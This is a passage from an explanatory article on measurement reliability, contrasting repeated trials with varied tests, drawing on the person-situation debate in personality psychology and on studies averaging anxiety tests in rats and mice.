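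An experimenter who runs only the first design gets a much higher number. Scores on the same test on two days correlate at 0.40, close to the average repeatability in the literature, and the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.87 for the average of ten days. That number correctly describes how well the average measures a rat's behavior in this arena. For how fearful the rat is across tests, the same ten trials give only 0.43. In generalizability theory, the 0.87 comes from treating the test as a fixed facet, which means the conclusion applies only to that test. This moves the animal-by-test share of the variance from error into the lasting differences.

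The second design also overstates reliability. Two tests on the same day correlate at 0.35, so the formula gives 0.84 for ten tests, but the figure for lasting differences is 0.48. Lee and Harris give the same warning about coefficient alpha, the reliability measure psychologists report most often. It is based on how well a test's items agree on a single occasion, so it is likely to be too high for anyone who wants to generalize to other occasions. Psychologists also normally treat items as fixed. JoonHo Lee did so for all six coefficients he computed, because treating the items as a sample from a wider field would have required alternative versions of each test or a description of that field, and the datasets have neither. He points out that a coefficient that counts the choice of items as error can't be higher than one that doesn't.

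Shavelson's *Generalizability Theory and Military Performance Measurements* (1991) uses invented data to show how far apart such figures can be. Five soldiers load a revolver, clear a stoppage and unload it, at two test stations on two occasions, while four observers time them. Averaged over stations, occasions and observers, the soldiers' times on the three tasks agree almost perfectly, with a reliability of 0.99 for a single task. But the observers disagree about who is fast, and the soldiers' standing shifts between occasions. If these differences count as error, his variance figures give a coefficient of only 0.41 for one observer timing one task once. Timing all three tasks raises it to 0.43, while timing a single task on two occasions with two observers raises it to 0.59. The soldiers' standing depends much more on the observer than on the task, so a tester who assumed that variety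 of tasks always matters most would gain little reliability here by adding tasks.

All these coefficients measure how reliably the animals are ranked. When a shelter compares a dog's score with a fixed limit, the harshness of the test and the strictness of the observer also matter, even if they raise every dog's score equally. Generalizability theory has a second coefficient for such comparisons, the index of dependability, which counts these shifts as error too. *Introduction to Generalizability Theory* (2025), a set of teaching slides from the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), gives an example with three tasks and two raters. The coefficient is 0.74 for ranking people and 0.68 for comparing each person with a fixed standard.

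### Errors that every trial shares

Averaging removes whatever changes from trial to trial and keeps whatever stays the same. A door that slams during one trial in ten adds a random error, which mostly averages out. A noisy pump beside one rat's cage adds the same error to all ten of that rat's scores, so the full error remains in the average. Whether an influence averages out can also depend on the design. If an evaluator who distrusts black dogs scores every trial, her distrust affects every score and remains in the average. If ten evaluators score one trial each, her distrust has only a tenth of that effect, unless the others share it.

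The most serious shared error comes from an apparatus that measures the wrong thing. Suppose the number of squares a rat crosses has a repeatability of 0.40, but only 0.10 of the variance comes from lasting differences in fearfulness. The other 0.30 comes from lasting differences in activity, which in this example are unrelated to fear. Averaging has the following effect:

| Trials averaged | Reliability | Correlation with fearfulness | Correlation with activity |
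|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.87 |

The average of ten trials measures fearfulness better than one trial does. But its correlation with fearfulness can't exceed 0.50, and it is mainly a good measure of activity. Its reliability of 0.87 would look excellent in a published paper, and readers could easily take it as support for the label "fearfulness".

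Measuring reliability can't reveal this mistake. Lee and Harris explain that systematic error can lower validity but not reliability, and that any systematic error included in the calculation is counted with the true differences, which raises the coefficient. Their example is a mathematics test that partly depends on how well the pupils read. Adding more questions of the same kind would make the test a more precise measure of the mixture of arithmetic and reading.

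Using different tests helps as long as the tests have different faults. If the open field partly measures activity, a second test partly measures appetite and a third depends on eyesight, these influences fall into the animal-by-test part and shrink as the number of tests grows, while the fearfulness that all three measure remains. Using different tests doesn't help if they share the same fault. An active rat will tend to look bold in the open field, the emergence test and the novel object test. Activity is then included in the animal part itself, the 0.20 at the top of the table of shares. The generalizability coefficient would still be 0.71 for ten such tests on ten days, but it would describe a blend of boldness and activity. To separate the two, the experimenter needs a test in which a frightened animal moves more, a direct measure of activity in a familiar cage, or some behaviour outside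 the tests that fearfulness ought to predict.

Peh and colleagues describe a recent case from hiring. An employer who wants to know how well people work with an AI assistant has to let them use one during the test. A candidate can then paste each task into the assistant, submit the reply, and perhaps score as well as a skilled user. If the assistant can do most of the tasks alone, adding more of them would only measure the assistant's ability more reliably. They propose running the assistant alone on every task beforehand and measuring how often it succeeds. This addresses the error in the choice of tasks, which averaging can't remove.

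### How an extra test can make a battery worse

The large benefit of variety in the ten-trial example does not justify adding every available test, because the calculation assumed that all ten tests reflect fearfulness equally well. A test that has little to do with fearfulness adds to the total lasting differences between animals that are specific to that test.

Suppose a fear score has a reliability of 0.50 and correlates with true fearfulness at 0.60. The experimenter adds a test of running speed, which has a reliability of 0.90 but is unrelated to fearfulness and to the fear score, then puts both scores on the same scale and averages them. The average has a reliability of 0.70, halfway between the two, and its correlation with fearfulness is 0.60 / √2, or 0.42. Adding the speed test has improved reliability, the usual index of quality, a good deal while making the battery a clearly worse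 measure of fearfulness.

Even a test that carries some information about fearfulness can do this. If the new test has nothing in common with the first score except fearfulness, and both count equally, it must correlate with fearfulness at about 0.33 or more to improve the average. Giving the weaker test less weight lowers that threshold. With ideal weights an extra test never does harm, since a useless one gets a weight of zero, but finding those weights requires knowing how each test relates to fearfulness, which the experimenter usually doesn't know. Dropping every test that agrees poorly with the rest is a risky substitute, because in a battery where most tests measure activity, it would remove the one good test of fear first.

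## What psychologists found when they averaged people's behaviour

For decades psychologists argued over whether people have broad traits such as honesty, and much of the argument was about whether to look at single acts or at averages. It began with data from American schoolchildren in the 1920s.

### Honesty and generosity in schoolchildren

Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave about 11,000 pupils 33 behavioural tests of honesty, generosity and self-control, and published the results between 1928 and 1930. As Krahe recounts in *Situation cognition and coherence in personality*, they gave the children chances to cheat, lie and steal without letting them know that anyone was watching. They set up each temptation in several settings, so that a child could steal money at a party, during a game or in a classroom. In one of the five "service" tests, which measured generosity, they gave each child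 a filled pencil box and counted how many items the child gave away.

Children who cheated more than others in one test lied or stole only slightly more in the next. Average correlations between the measures of dishonesty ran from about zero to 0.31, and two service tests typically correlated at about 0.20. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.20 means that the more generous of two children in one test has only a 56% chance of being the more generous in another. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is specific to situations rather than a single lasting tendency. They argued that one should predict whether a child will cheat from how far the situation encourages or discourages cheating.

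In the same data, the combined score on the service tests correlated at 0.61 with the children's reputation among their teachers and classmates. The 0.20 is a correlation between one test and another, so it is fairer to compare the 0.61 with the average correlation between a single test and reputation. If five equally weighted scores, each with a variance of 1, correlate at 0.20, their sum has a variance of 5 + 20 × 0.20 = 9 and a standard deviation of 3. For that sum to correlate at 0.61 with reputation, the single tests must correlate with reputation at 0.61 × 3/5, or about 0.37, on average. Combining the tests therefore raised the correlation from about 0.37 to 0.61, a large gain.

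Reputation is itself an average, because teachers and classmates see a child on many days. It may also contain errors they share. For instance, a teacher might assume that a pupil with good marks is generous.

Gordon Allport, a leading trait psychologist, objected in 1937 that Hartshorne and May had not shown that their tests measured the same thing from a child's point of view. A child with plenty of pocket money might lie to escape punishment but have no reason to steal. Calling that child inconsistent assumes, as the researchers did, that lying and stealing belong together, an assumption the child might not share. Allport also pointed out that correlations across thousands of children describe how the children compare with one another, so they can be low even if each child follows a regular pattern of their own.

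### Mischel's challenge

Walter Mischel used such figures to make a general case against broad traits in his 1968 book *Personality and Assessment*. He reviewed several studies, including Hartshorne and May's, that correlated people's behaviour in one situation with their behaviour in another. The correlations were never higher than about 0.3 to 0.4, according to William Fleeson's *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (2004). The most talkative people at a party, for example, are not likely to be the most talkative in a seminar. *The Person-Situation Debate*, a textbook chapter from W. W. Norton, says Mischel held that behaviour is too inconsistent for global traits to describe individuals accurately.

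Mischel did not claim that people have no personality. Looking back in 2004, he wrote that researchers had looked for it in the wrong places because they assumed it must show up as a stable ranking of people from one situation to the next. In his view, adapting one's behaviour to the situation is often sensible, and extreme uniformity can be a sign that someone is not coping.

### Epstein's averages over days

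Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that most of the studies behind the low correlations had measured behaviour only once or a few times. He argued that a trait is a broad tendency, so it can predict how someone acts on average but not what they do on one occasion. He supported this with four studies, which Krahe describes in *Personality and Social Psychology*.

In Epstein's first study, people reported their emotions every day for about a month. For six pleasant emotions, such as feeling happy or calm, the correlation between the first day's reports and the second day's was 0.36 on average. When Epstein averaged the reports from all the odd days and those from all the even days, the two averages correlated at 0.88. In the second study, a peer recorded each person's impulsive and sociable behaviour for two weeks. The third covered twelve days and used objective measures, such as heart rate and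 borrowing a pencil from the tutor. In both studies, the measures became more stable as Epstein averaged over more days. In the fourth, Epstein averaged self-reports and objective measures over 14 days and found that the averages correlated substantially with scores on standard personality questionnaires.

With about 15 days in each half, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts a rise from 0.36 to 0.89, almost exactly the observed 0.88. This suggests that one day's deviations were mostly unrelated to the next day's, or at least that any relationship had little effect on the calculation. But a month of misery after a broken engagement would lower the averages of both halves and, like the rat's two-week infection, look like a lasting tendency.

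Single days also gave a misleading picture of which behaviours were stable. Self-punishment correlated at −0.04 between the first two days, while a tendency to discharge tension correlated at 0.81. After averaging, most of that difference disappeared, and the correlations ranged from about 0.70 to 0.90. A researcher who had stopped after two days might have rejected self-punishment as unstable.

Averaging didn't make everyone predictable. Epstein also calculated reliability separately for each participant, and for pleasant emotions it ranged from 0.13 to 0.95. Krahe notes that someone at the bottom of that range may still follow a pattern, though not one that stays the same from day to day.

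In a paper the following year, Epstein distinguished averaging over people, situations, time and measurement methods. His four studies examined only averaging over time, a limitation that turned out to be important.

J. Philippe Rushton, Charles Brainerd and Michael Pressley stated the argument in general form in 1983 and called it the principle of aggregation. It holds that the sum of several measurements is a more stable and less biased estimate than any one of them. They argued that relationships in many parts of psychology, such as the one between moral judgement and altruistic behaviour, looked weak because researchers had taken too few measurements of one or both variables. Aggregation reduces bias only if the measurements are biased in different ways.

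Epstein wrote in the 1980 paper that averaging is less necessary when an experiment involves people so deeply that its effect outweighs the peculiarities of the situation. A threat to someone's career might be an example. He also warned that inappropriate averaging loses information and can lower both reliability and validity, as when an experimenter adds a running-speed test to a measure of fear.

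### Mischel and Peake's students

Mischel and his colleague Philip Peake accepted that averaging over days makes behaviour look more stable. They denied that it makes people more consistent from one situation to another. In 1982 they published data on 63 students at Carleton College in Minnesota, using 19 kinds of behaviour that were meant to show conscientiousness, such as attending lectures, handing in work on time and keeping a tidy room. They recorded these behaviours repeatedly, which let them compare single observations with averages:

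| Average correlation | Single observations | Averaged over occasions |
|---|---|---|
| Same behaviour at different times | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| Different behaviours | 0.08 | 0.13 |

Averaging more than doubled the stability of each behaviour, but the correlation between different behaviours stayed very low. A student whose room was tidy in October usually had a tidy room in November, but was only slightly more likely than others to hand in essays on time. Mischel and Peake suggested that people believe in broad traits because they notice that each behaviour is stable over time and mistake this for consistency across different behaviours.

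Noise explains little of the gap. Correcting for attenuation gives 0.13 / 0.65 = 0.20 for the averaged figures and 0.08 / 0.29 = 0.28 for the single observations. So even if Mischel and Peake had watched the students for an unlimited number of days, two of these behaviours would typically have correlated at only about 0.2 to 0.3. Most of the lasting differences in students' lecture attendance, for example, were specific to lecture attendance. An experimenter who tests a rat repeatedly in the same arena faces the same limit.

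Epstein answered Mischel and Peake in *The stability of confusion* (1983), but an argument in his 1980 paper already applies to their table. He wrote there that behaviour is often highly specific to its situation, and that researchers need to allow for this, for instance by averaging over situations as well as occasions. Mischel and Peake's table compares one behaviour with one other, so each score covers only one situation, even when it is averaged over many days.

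The behaviours combined are a much more reliable measure than any one alone. If 19 behaviours correlate at 0.13 on average, the Spearman-Brown formula gives their total a reliability of 19 × 0.13 / (1 + 18 × 0.13) = 0.74, so a second set of 19 similar behaviours should rank the students in much the same order. The 0.13 is the relevant figure for guessing from a tidy room whether a student will hand in an essay on time, and the 0.74 for predicting how well a student will meet a whole year's varied obligations.

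The higher figure does not prove that conscientiousness is a single trait. The average correlation would also be 0.13 if the 19 behaviours fell into four unrelated groups, with correlations of about 0.6 within each group and zero between groups. One group might be about tidiness and another about punctuality. "Conscientious" would then cover four separate tendencies, and a person's total would reliably predict their total on a second set of behaviours only if that set contained the same groups in the same proportions.

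Other researchers questioned whether consistency was that low. According to Krahe, two reanalyses of the Carleton data, one by James Conley and one by Sampo Paunonen and Douglas Jackson, found substantially more consistency than Mischel and Peake had. Ed Diener and Randy Larsen wrote in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency* (1984) that there had been too little research on consistency in natural settings, so they collected new data. They measured a wide range of feelings, thoughts and actions and found that the responses that were most stable over time were also the most consistent across situations. Stability was generally only somewhat higher than consistency. The very large gap between stability and consistency at Carleton may therefore be partly due to the behaviours that Mischel and Peake chose.

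### What an average can hide

Mischel and Peake also objected that averaging over situations erases how a person responds to each one. An experiment on helping by Daniel Romer and colleagues (1986) illustrates the problem. They used a questionnaire to classify people as altruists, as "receptive givers", who help in the expectation of something in return, or as selfish. They then asked the participants to take part in a study, offering some of them course credit and telling the others they would get none. Altruists helped more often without credit, and receptive givers helped more often with it. An average over the two conditions would show that both groups helped more than the selfish people, but it would hide their opposite responses to the reward, which someone deciding whether to offer one would need to know.

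Thomas Monson and colleagues (1982) offered a less favourable explanation of why averages predict so well. A larger collection of situations is more likely to include at least one in which a trait predicts behaviour well, and that one may account for most of the correlation. They showed that once a set of behaviours contained one that was easy to predict, adding others didn't raise the correlation with the trait. They also found that introversion and extraversion predicted behaviour better when the situation put little pressure on people to act either way. Almost everyone is quiet at a funeral, so adding a dozen funerals to the average would do little to show who is talkative. On this view, it might be better to look for the few situations that reveal differences between people.

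Both objections bear on which behaviours to average, and two studies from the same period suggest that the choice matters. Robert Gifford (1982) found that a set of different friendly acts correlated more strongly with a questionnaire measure of friendliness than repeated observations of a single act did. This is direct evidence for variety over repetition, at least for that trait. Debbie Moskowitz (1982) observed children for eight weeks and recorded five behaviours for dominance, such as giving commands, and five for dependency, such as seeking help. A combined score from four of the dominance behaviours predicted the fifth better than any one of them did. This wasn't true of the dependency behaviours, which had little in common even after weeks of averaging. Dependency may not be a single tendency in children, or the five behaviours may have been poor signs of it.

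David Buss and Kenneth Craik tried to make the choice of acts less arbitrary. In their method, people think of, for example, the most dominant person they know and list things that person has done. Other people rate how typical each act is of dominance, and researchers then count how often someone performs the acts over a set period. Buss and Craik treat a trait word as a summary of what a person has done so far, which can help predict behaviour but does not explain it. Their method answers part of Allport's objection, since the choice no longer depends on one researcher's judgement. But it relies on observers' interpretations of the acts, which may differ from those of the person performing them.

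### A trait as a distribution of states

Fleeson argues that both sides were right. He had people carry small electronic organizers for a few weeks. Several times a day, they rated how well their current behaviour fitted each of five broad traits, such as extraversion and conscientiousness, on a scale from 1 to 7. The ratings gave each person a distribution for each trait, showing how often they had acted at each level.

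These distributions were wide. The typical person's behaviour varied more from one occasion to another than people's averages differed from one another. It varied as much as their happiness and distress, which most people think of as passing states. Yet each person's average hardly changed. Fleeson found that people's averages for one week typically correlated at around 0.9 with their averages for another.

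People's behaviour can vary widely from hour to hour while their weekly averages remain almost perfectly stable. If someone makes five reports a day, a weekly average contains 35. By the Spearman-Brown formula, weekly averages then correlate at 0.90 even if a single report has a repeatability of only about 0.20. In Fleeson's account, a trait is the whole distribution of a person's states, so an extravert acts in an extraverted way more often than most people but is still quiet quite often.

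Fleeson reports that defenders of traits and their critics had largely conceded each other's main point. The defenders accepted that a trait is little help in predicting what someone will do at a given moment, and the critics accepted that it predicts average behaviour over longer periods very well. *How Stable, Really?* (2022) describes later research by Fleeson and Patrick Gallagher that suggests the defenders conceded slightly too much. Across a number of studies, people's scores on trait questionnaires predicted their average behaviour and also predicted single reports taken at random well. Even so, behaviour varied more within individuals than between them.

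The correlation of 0.9 also doesn't explain why people's averages are so stable. Each weekly average covers the situations a person met that week, and these tend to recur. A salesperson who talks to strangers all day will report extraverted behaviour every week, just as a rat that lives beside a noisy pump looks timid in every trial. People also rated their own behaviour, so a fixed belief such as "I'm an outgoing person" could have raised every rating they gave.

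*Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* (2026), a newer study of daily life, provides some evidence on the first possibility. It reports that lasting differences between people accounted for 48% of the variation in extraverted behaviour and 58% in agreeable behaviour, with the other three traits in between. Participants also described the situations they were in. Lasting differences accounted for only 11% of the variation in how much a situation involved duties or socializing, and for at most 25% on any dimension measured. People's behaviour was much more repeatable than their situations as they saw them, which makes it less likely that recurring situations alone kept their behaviour steady. The study doesn't help with the second possibility, because the behaviour ratings could still reflect what people believe about themselves.

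## Averaging over days and tests in rats and mice

In 1985, Klaus-Peter Ossenkopp and Dwight Mazmanian applied Epstein's argument to rats in the open field, measuring the correlations between several behaviours that researchers treat as signs of fear. When scored by single minutes, the behaviours appeared only weakly related, with an average correlation of 0.17, ignoring sign. The average rose to 0.37 for whole sessions and 0.55 for all four sessions together.

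Behaviours scored in the same session can also correlate because of a temporary influence, such as a stomach ache. If such influences had been the main link between the behaviours, the correlation would have fallen as Ossenkopp and Mazmanian averaged over more sessions. It rose, so the lasting differences between rats must have been more closely related than the temporary ones.

### Four days in the same arena

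Tachibana (1985), in *Higher reliability and closer relationship between open-field test measures on aggregation data*, cited Epstein and asked whether adding up days also makes each rat's scores more repeatable. Tachibana tested 80 young male rats, four from each of 20 litters, in a brightly lit white arena for three minutes a day on four consecutive days, and scored seven measures. The first column below averages the four correlations between one of the first two days and one of the last two. The second gives the correlation between the totals for the first two days and the last two.

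| Measure | Single days | Two-day totals |
|---|---|---|
| Squares entered | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Rearing on the hind legs | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Entries into the central square | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| Droppings | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Delay before the first dropping | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Urination | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Delay before urinating | 0.36 | 0.50 |

Every measure was more reliable in the second column than in the first. The first column averages 0.35 and the second 0.51, close to the 0.52 that the Spearman-Brown formula predicts from the first. By the same formula, a total over all four days would have a reliability of about 0.67. Tachibana could not check that figure because there were no further days to compare the total with.

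Combining days also made some relationships between measures clearer. The number of squares a rat entered was almost uncorrelated with its droppings on the first day (0.01) and the second (−0.04). For the total of days two to four, the correlation was −0.22, meaning that rats which moved more tended to leave fewer droppings. Tachibana then averaged the four brothers in each litter and got −0.40. This last result deserves less weight because it rests on only 20 data points, too few to distinguish −0.40 from zero at the usual 5% level, and because it describes litters rather than individual rats.

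We can learn little about temperament from the largest correlations in the data. Urination and the delay before it correlated at about −0.9, but both measures come from the same event, and a rat that never urinated automatically got the longest delay. Combining the two would give almost no more information about the rat than using one alone.

### Fourteen weeks in the life of an inbred mouse

Tachibana's four days were consecutive, so a rat could have had a mild infection throughout. Vidal (2015), in *The third component, or intangible variation, is relatively consistent along time*, spread four rounds of testing over about fourteen weeks, starting when the mice were 8 weeks old. In each round, a mouse spent five minutes in an open field and five in an elevated plus-maze. The 40 mice belonged to one inbred strain, so they were nearly identical genetically, and they grew up under the same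 conditions. Some still crossed far more squares than others, and Vidal wanted to know whether the same mice did so every time.

Vidal ranked the mice in each round, averaged their ranks in rounds one and three, and correlated these averages with those for rounds two and four. The correlations for walking were between about 0.6 and 0.75 for both sexes in either apparatus. The correlation for droppings in the open field was 0.74 in males but 0.23 in females. The margins of error are wide because there were only about 20 animals of each sex. For example, the correlation of 0.65 for males walking near the arena's walls could plausibly be anything from 0.26 to 0.86.

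Pairing odd rounds with even ones also makes some of the measures look more stable. In the larger batch of males, walking in the closed arms of the maze correlated at 0.71 between the first two rounds and at 0.56 between the last two, but at only 0.15 between the second and third. The odd and even averages each contain one early and one late round, and they correlated at 0.61. Vidal's figures imply that an average of the first two rounds would have correlated with an average of the last two at only about 0.27. This batch had just 15 mice, so the low correlation between the second and third rounds may be chance. If it is real, these mice had one fairly steady tendency at 10 weeks and another at 20, which would matter to anyone who wants to predict adult behaviour from tests on young animals.

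These mice had almost the same genes, so genes can't explain much of the lasting differences between them. Vidal calls the unexplained differences "intangible variation" and leaves their origin open. The differences lasted, at least in part, for weeks, which is enough for the measurement problem.

### When the arena is no longer new

Neither experiment can show that a rat that keeps to the walls of an arena is fearful elsewhere, because averaging does not remove its particular reaction to that arena. Repeating the test also has a drawback, because the arena is unfamiliar to the rat only the first time.

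Tachibana's figures show this for walking. The number of squares a rat entered on the first day had an average correlation of only 0.26 with the numbers on the three later days, which correlated with one another at 0.50. An experimenter who dropped the first day would get a more consistent score, with a reliability of about 0.75 for the remaining three days. But the arena was new only on the first day, so that day is probably the best one for seeing fear of a new place. For droppings, the first day correlated with the later days about as strongly (0.34 on average) as the later days did with one another (0.32).

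Ossenkopp, Sorenson and Mazmanian (1994) studied this change directly in *Factor analysis of open-field behavior in the rat (Rattus norvegicus)*. They gave 26 adult male rats four sessions of four minutes each, 48 hours apart, and took eleven measures in each session. Factor analysis looks for a few underlying dimensions that could explain the correlations among many measures. The ordinary kind uses a table of animals by measures, so researchers with several sessions have to add them up or analyse each separately. Ossenkopp and colleagues used a form that analyses animals, measures and days together, so it can show whether a dimension becomes more or less prominent over time.

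The analysis produced two dimensions. The first, named emotional reactivity, combined droppings, urination and a long delay before entering the middle of the arena, and was most prominent in the first session. The second, named exploration, consisted mainly of activity in the middle and was most prominent in the third and fourth sessions. These names are interpretations, and 26 rats are few for such an analysis, but the pattern agrees with Whimbey and Denenberg's finding that movement means something different on the first day than on later ones. A total over four sessions may be very reliable even though it mixes early scores that mostly reflect fear with later scores that mostly reflect exploration.

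Plus-maze scores can stop varying between animals. No mouse in Vidal's first batch entered the open arms in the third or fourth round. When every mouse scores zero, the trial can't show which is more fearful, and including it in an average doesn't change their ranking. The test also loses sensitivity to anti-anxiety drugs after an animal's first visit to the maze. This loss lasts at least two weeks and can occur even when the second maze is a different one.

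In the light-dark box, unlike the plus-maze, a mouse's first score seems to carry over to later trials, when the box is familiar. Bicakci, Sarkar and colleagues (2022), in *Anxiolytic-like Effects of the Positive GABAB Receptor Modulator GS39783*, tested 12 mice in the box six times and saw no change in the average time they spent in the light. They also divided the mice into an anxious and a non-anxious half after the first trial, and the two halves still differed in every later trial. The score therefore can't depend wholly on novelty, though it might depend on something other than fear, such as how strongly a mouse dislikes bright light.

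The main experiment by Bicakci and colleagues shows another use for a spare trial. They tested 45 mice in the light-dark box after an inactive injection and after two doses of GS39783, a drug they thought might reduce anxiety. The drug had no effect on average. But the mice that were in the most anxious third after the inactive injection spent more time in the light after the drug, and anxiety after the inactive injection accounted for 20% of the variation in how much each mouse improved.

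Much or all of this could have happened even if the drug had no effect, because mice that get an extreme score in one trial tend to get a more ordinary one in the next. If a test has repeatability R and nothing changes between two trials, the first score accounts for (1 − R)/2 of the variation in the change from the first to the second, or 20% when R is 0.6. To find out whether anxious mice respond more to the drug, an experimenter needs two drug-free trials, one to sort the mice and another as the baseline. In a further experiment by Bicakci and colleagues, the mice did have an earlier drug-free trial, and their scores in it had no relationship with the drug's effect, although the mice had received electric shocks in between.

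### Three tests, three times each

Varga and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to use averaging in rodents. They examined whether scores repeat, as Tachibana and Vidal mainly had, but also asked what an average can predict that a single trial can't. For three weeks, they gave each animal the elevated plus-maze, the open field and the light-dark box, each once a week, varying the order between animals. In a fourth week, they repeated the tests under brighter light, which rodents avoid. They did this with 54 male rats and 40 male mice, and used versions of the procedure with 27 female rats, 28 male rats of another strain that later underwent fear conditioning, and 30 male rats in an experiment on social isolation.

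They built three kinds of score. First they put each variable on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is the lowest value in the group and 1 the highest, and reversed its sign so that a higher score meant more anxiety. If the rats spend between 0 and 80 seconds on the open arms, for example, a rat that spends 20 seconds gets −0.25 and one that spends 60 seconds gets −0.75. The scores then differ in what goes into them:

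| Score | Rats | Mice |
|---|---|---|
| Single measure | Time in the exposed zone, first trial of one test | Entries into the exposed zone, first trial of one test |
| Summary measure | Average of time and entries over three trials of one test | Average of entries over three trials of one test |
| Composite score | Average over the different tests, using either first trials or summary measures | The same, using entries only |

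This scaling makes seconds and entries comparable, but it depends on the two most extreme animals. If one rat spent 300 seconds on the open arms, all the others would bunch near zero, and the plus-maze would have little effect on how they ranked on the composite score.

Single measures from different tests did not correlate consistently, which is the usual finding and a main reason for doubting that these tests measure a common trait. The summary measures did correlate significantly, in both rats and mice. To see how combining measures helped, Varga and colleagues tried many combinations and gave each a complexity from 1 to 9, the number of variables multiplied by the number of trials. In the male rats, the correlation between tests rose by about 0.019 for each point of complexity, or about 0.15 from the simplest score to the most complex. This is a meaningful gain, but it does not make the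 three tests interchangeable.

### What the averages predicted

In the fourth week, with more light, summary measures again predicted an animal's behaviour more accurately than single measures. Composite scores were more accurate still, with a correlation of up to 0.78, which is very high for rodent behaviour.

Varga and colleagues correlated each score with an identically composed score from the fourth week. They compared a composite of three tests from the first weeks with a composite of three tests from the last, so averaging reduced the noise in the outcome as well as in the predictor. Suppose two tendencies truly correlate at 0.9 and a single trial of each has a reliability of 0.4. Single trials will then correlate at 0.36. Raising the predictor's reliability to 0.8 increases the correlation to 0.51, and also raising the outcome's reliability to 0.67 increases it to 0.66. In this invented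 case, half of the gain comes from measuring the outcome better. That is a good reason to average, but someone who wants to predict a single future reaction should not expect the correlation of 0.78 that Varga and colleagues found.

The fourth week was also only partly a new situation, because the animals were entering the same three kinds of apparatus for the fourth time. In the light-dark box, the extra light hardly changed the male rats' behaviour, so the harsher condition was close to another ordinary trial for them.

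Fear conditioning is a more demanding check because it takes place in different surroundings. The animal learns that one chamber is dangerous, usually through mild electric shocks, and the experimenter later measures how long it freezes there and in a safe chamber. Freezing in the safe chamber shows how far the fear has spread. Single measures were poor predictors of this, summary measures were better, and composite scores were best. Still, Varga and colleagues had weak accuracy when they used a statistical classifier to sort the 28 rats into those that froze little and those that froze a lot.

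In the isolation experiment, they raised some rats in groups of four from weaning and others alone, which tends to make rats anxious as adults. They then tested the rats only in the plus-maze and the light-dark box. The figures below give the difference between the isolated and group-raised rats in standard deviations.

| Scores used | Plus-maze | Light-dark box | Both tests combined |
|---|---|---|---|
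| First trial | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Second trial | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Third trial | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Average of first two | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Average of first three | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

The contrast between single and averaged plus-maze trials is weaker than Varga and colleagues make it sound. They emphasize that no single trial revealed the effect of isolation, while an average of two did. But a fourth trial, under brighter light, gave a p-value of 0.023, and the average of the first three gave 0.034. Only the average counts as significant, because the researchers corrected the single trials for four comparisons and the averages for three, and because the other single trials had much weaker results.

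The choice of test mattered more than repetition. One trial in the light-dark box separated the two groups better than three in the plus-maze, and averaging in later box trials did not improve on the first. In the plus-maze, including the third trial made the average worse at separating the groups, because their scores on that trial barely differed. Isolation may have made the rats more afraid of an unfamiliar maze, and by the third trial the maze was familiar. With 30 rats, the smaller difference could also be chance.

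Finally, Varga and colleagues looked for genes whose activity correlated with anxiety. They took 27 of the rats, chosen to cover the whole range of composite scores, and measured gene activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that helps to control anxiety. Summary measures correlated with more genes than single measures did, about three times as many for the light-dark box and eight times as many for the plus-maze. The genes linked to single measures mostly had to do with metabolism and stress, while those linked to summary measures often had to do with the brain's capacity to change its connections. This is what we would expect if single trials measure a passing state and averages measure a lasting trait.

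When Varga and colleagues measured 45 of the genes again with a second method, the two sets of results agreed significantly for only eight. They attributed most of the disagreement to differences in activity too small for the second method to detect. In the amygdala, another region involved in anxiety, seven of the 45 correlated with at least one of the anxiety scores. The number of significant genes is also an unreliable measure, because the activity of many genes rises and falls together. If a score happens to correlate with one such group in a sample of 27 rats, dozens of genes can become significant at once.

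### What the averages failed to predict

None of the scores predicted how strongly a rat startled at a loud noise. Varga and colleagues had included startle as one of the stressful situations for testing their scores, and they took the failure as a sign that the scores are specific to anxiety. They may be right, since a startle is a fast reflex and need not depend on temperament. But a correlation would also have counted in favour of the scores, so the lack of one is weak evidence for them at best.

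Differences in general activity could also explain the whole pattern. An active rat enters every part of an apparatus more often, including the exposed parts, and it probably also spends less time motionless in a chamber. Activity could therefore link the anxiety scores to freezing while leaving startle unaffected. How far a mouse moves is certainly a lasting characteristic. *Lockbox enrichment facilitates manipulative and cognitive activities for mice* recently reported that differences between individual animals explained most of the variation in distance travelled over three days of testing in three kinds of apparatus, including the open field and the plus-maze. The concern is greatest for the mice of Varga and colleagues, because their scores consist entirely of entries. Measuring each animal's home-cage activity and adjusting for it would show how much of the result remains.

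The stress hormone corticosterone did not correlate with the rats' anxiety scores either, whether it was measured at rest or just after a test. Bicakci and colleagues found no difference in corticosterone between mice that became more anxious after stress and mice that did not. A single blood sample is as noisy as a single behavioural trial, so a modest relationship could still exist. But these results make it hard to use the hormone as independent proof that a score measures anxiety.

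The composite score of all nine trials matched only two genes, both already identified with the light-dark box. If the three tests shared a common trait and differed only in their peculiarities, the composite should have been the best measure of that trait and matched more genes than any one test. Varga and colleagues call this "somewhat disappointing" and explain that the tests had largely separate sets of genes, perhaps because each brings out a different form of anxiety.

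That explanation fits the distinction between an animal's general tendency and its particular reaction to one test. Averaging three visits to the light-dark box removes much of the day-to-day noise but keeps both the general tendency and the reaction to the box. Most of the extra genes could then be linked to the reaction to the box, which is just as stable as the general tendency. On this reading, the summary measures capture something stable in the animal better than single measures do, but the gene results don't show that it is a trait common to all three tests. The correlations between tests and the link with freezing are better evidence for a common trait, though both are modest.

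### How much of the gain comes from repeating

In the rats, a single measure is the time spent in the exposed zone in one trial, while a summary measure adds both entries and two more trials. Comparing them therefore can't separate the effect of adding a variable from the effect of adding trials. The complexity score has the same problem, since it gives three variables from one trial as many points as one variable from three trials. Variables recorded in the same few minutes are all affected by the rat's mood, the noise in the corridor and other conditions that day, so adding a second one can help correct for a bad measurement but not for an unusual day.

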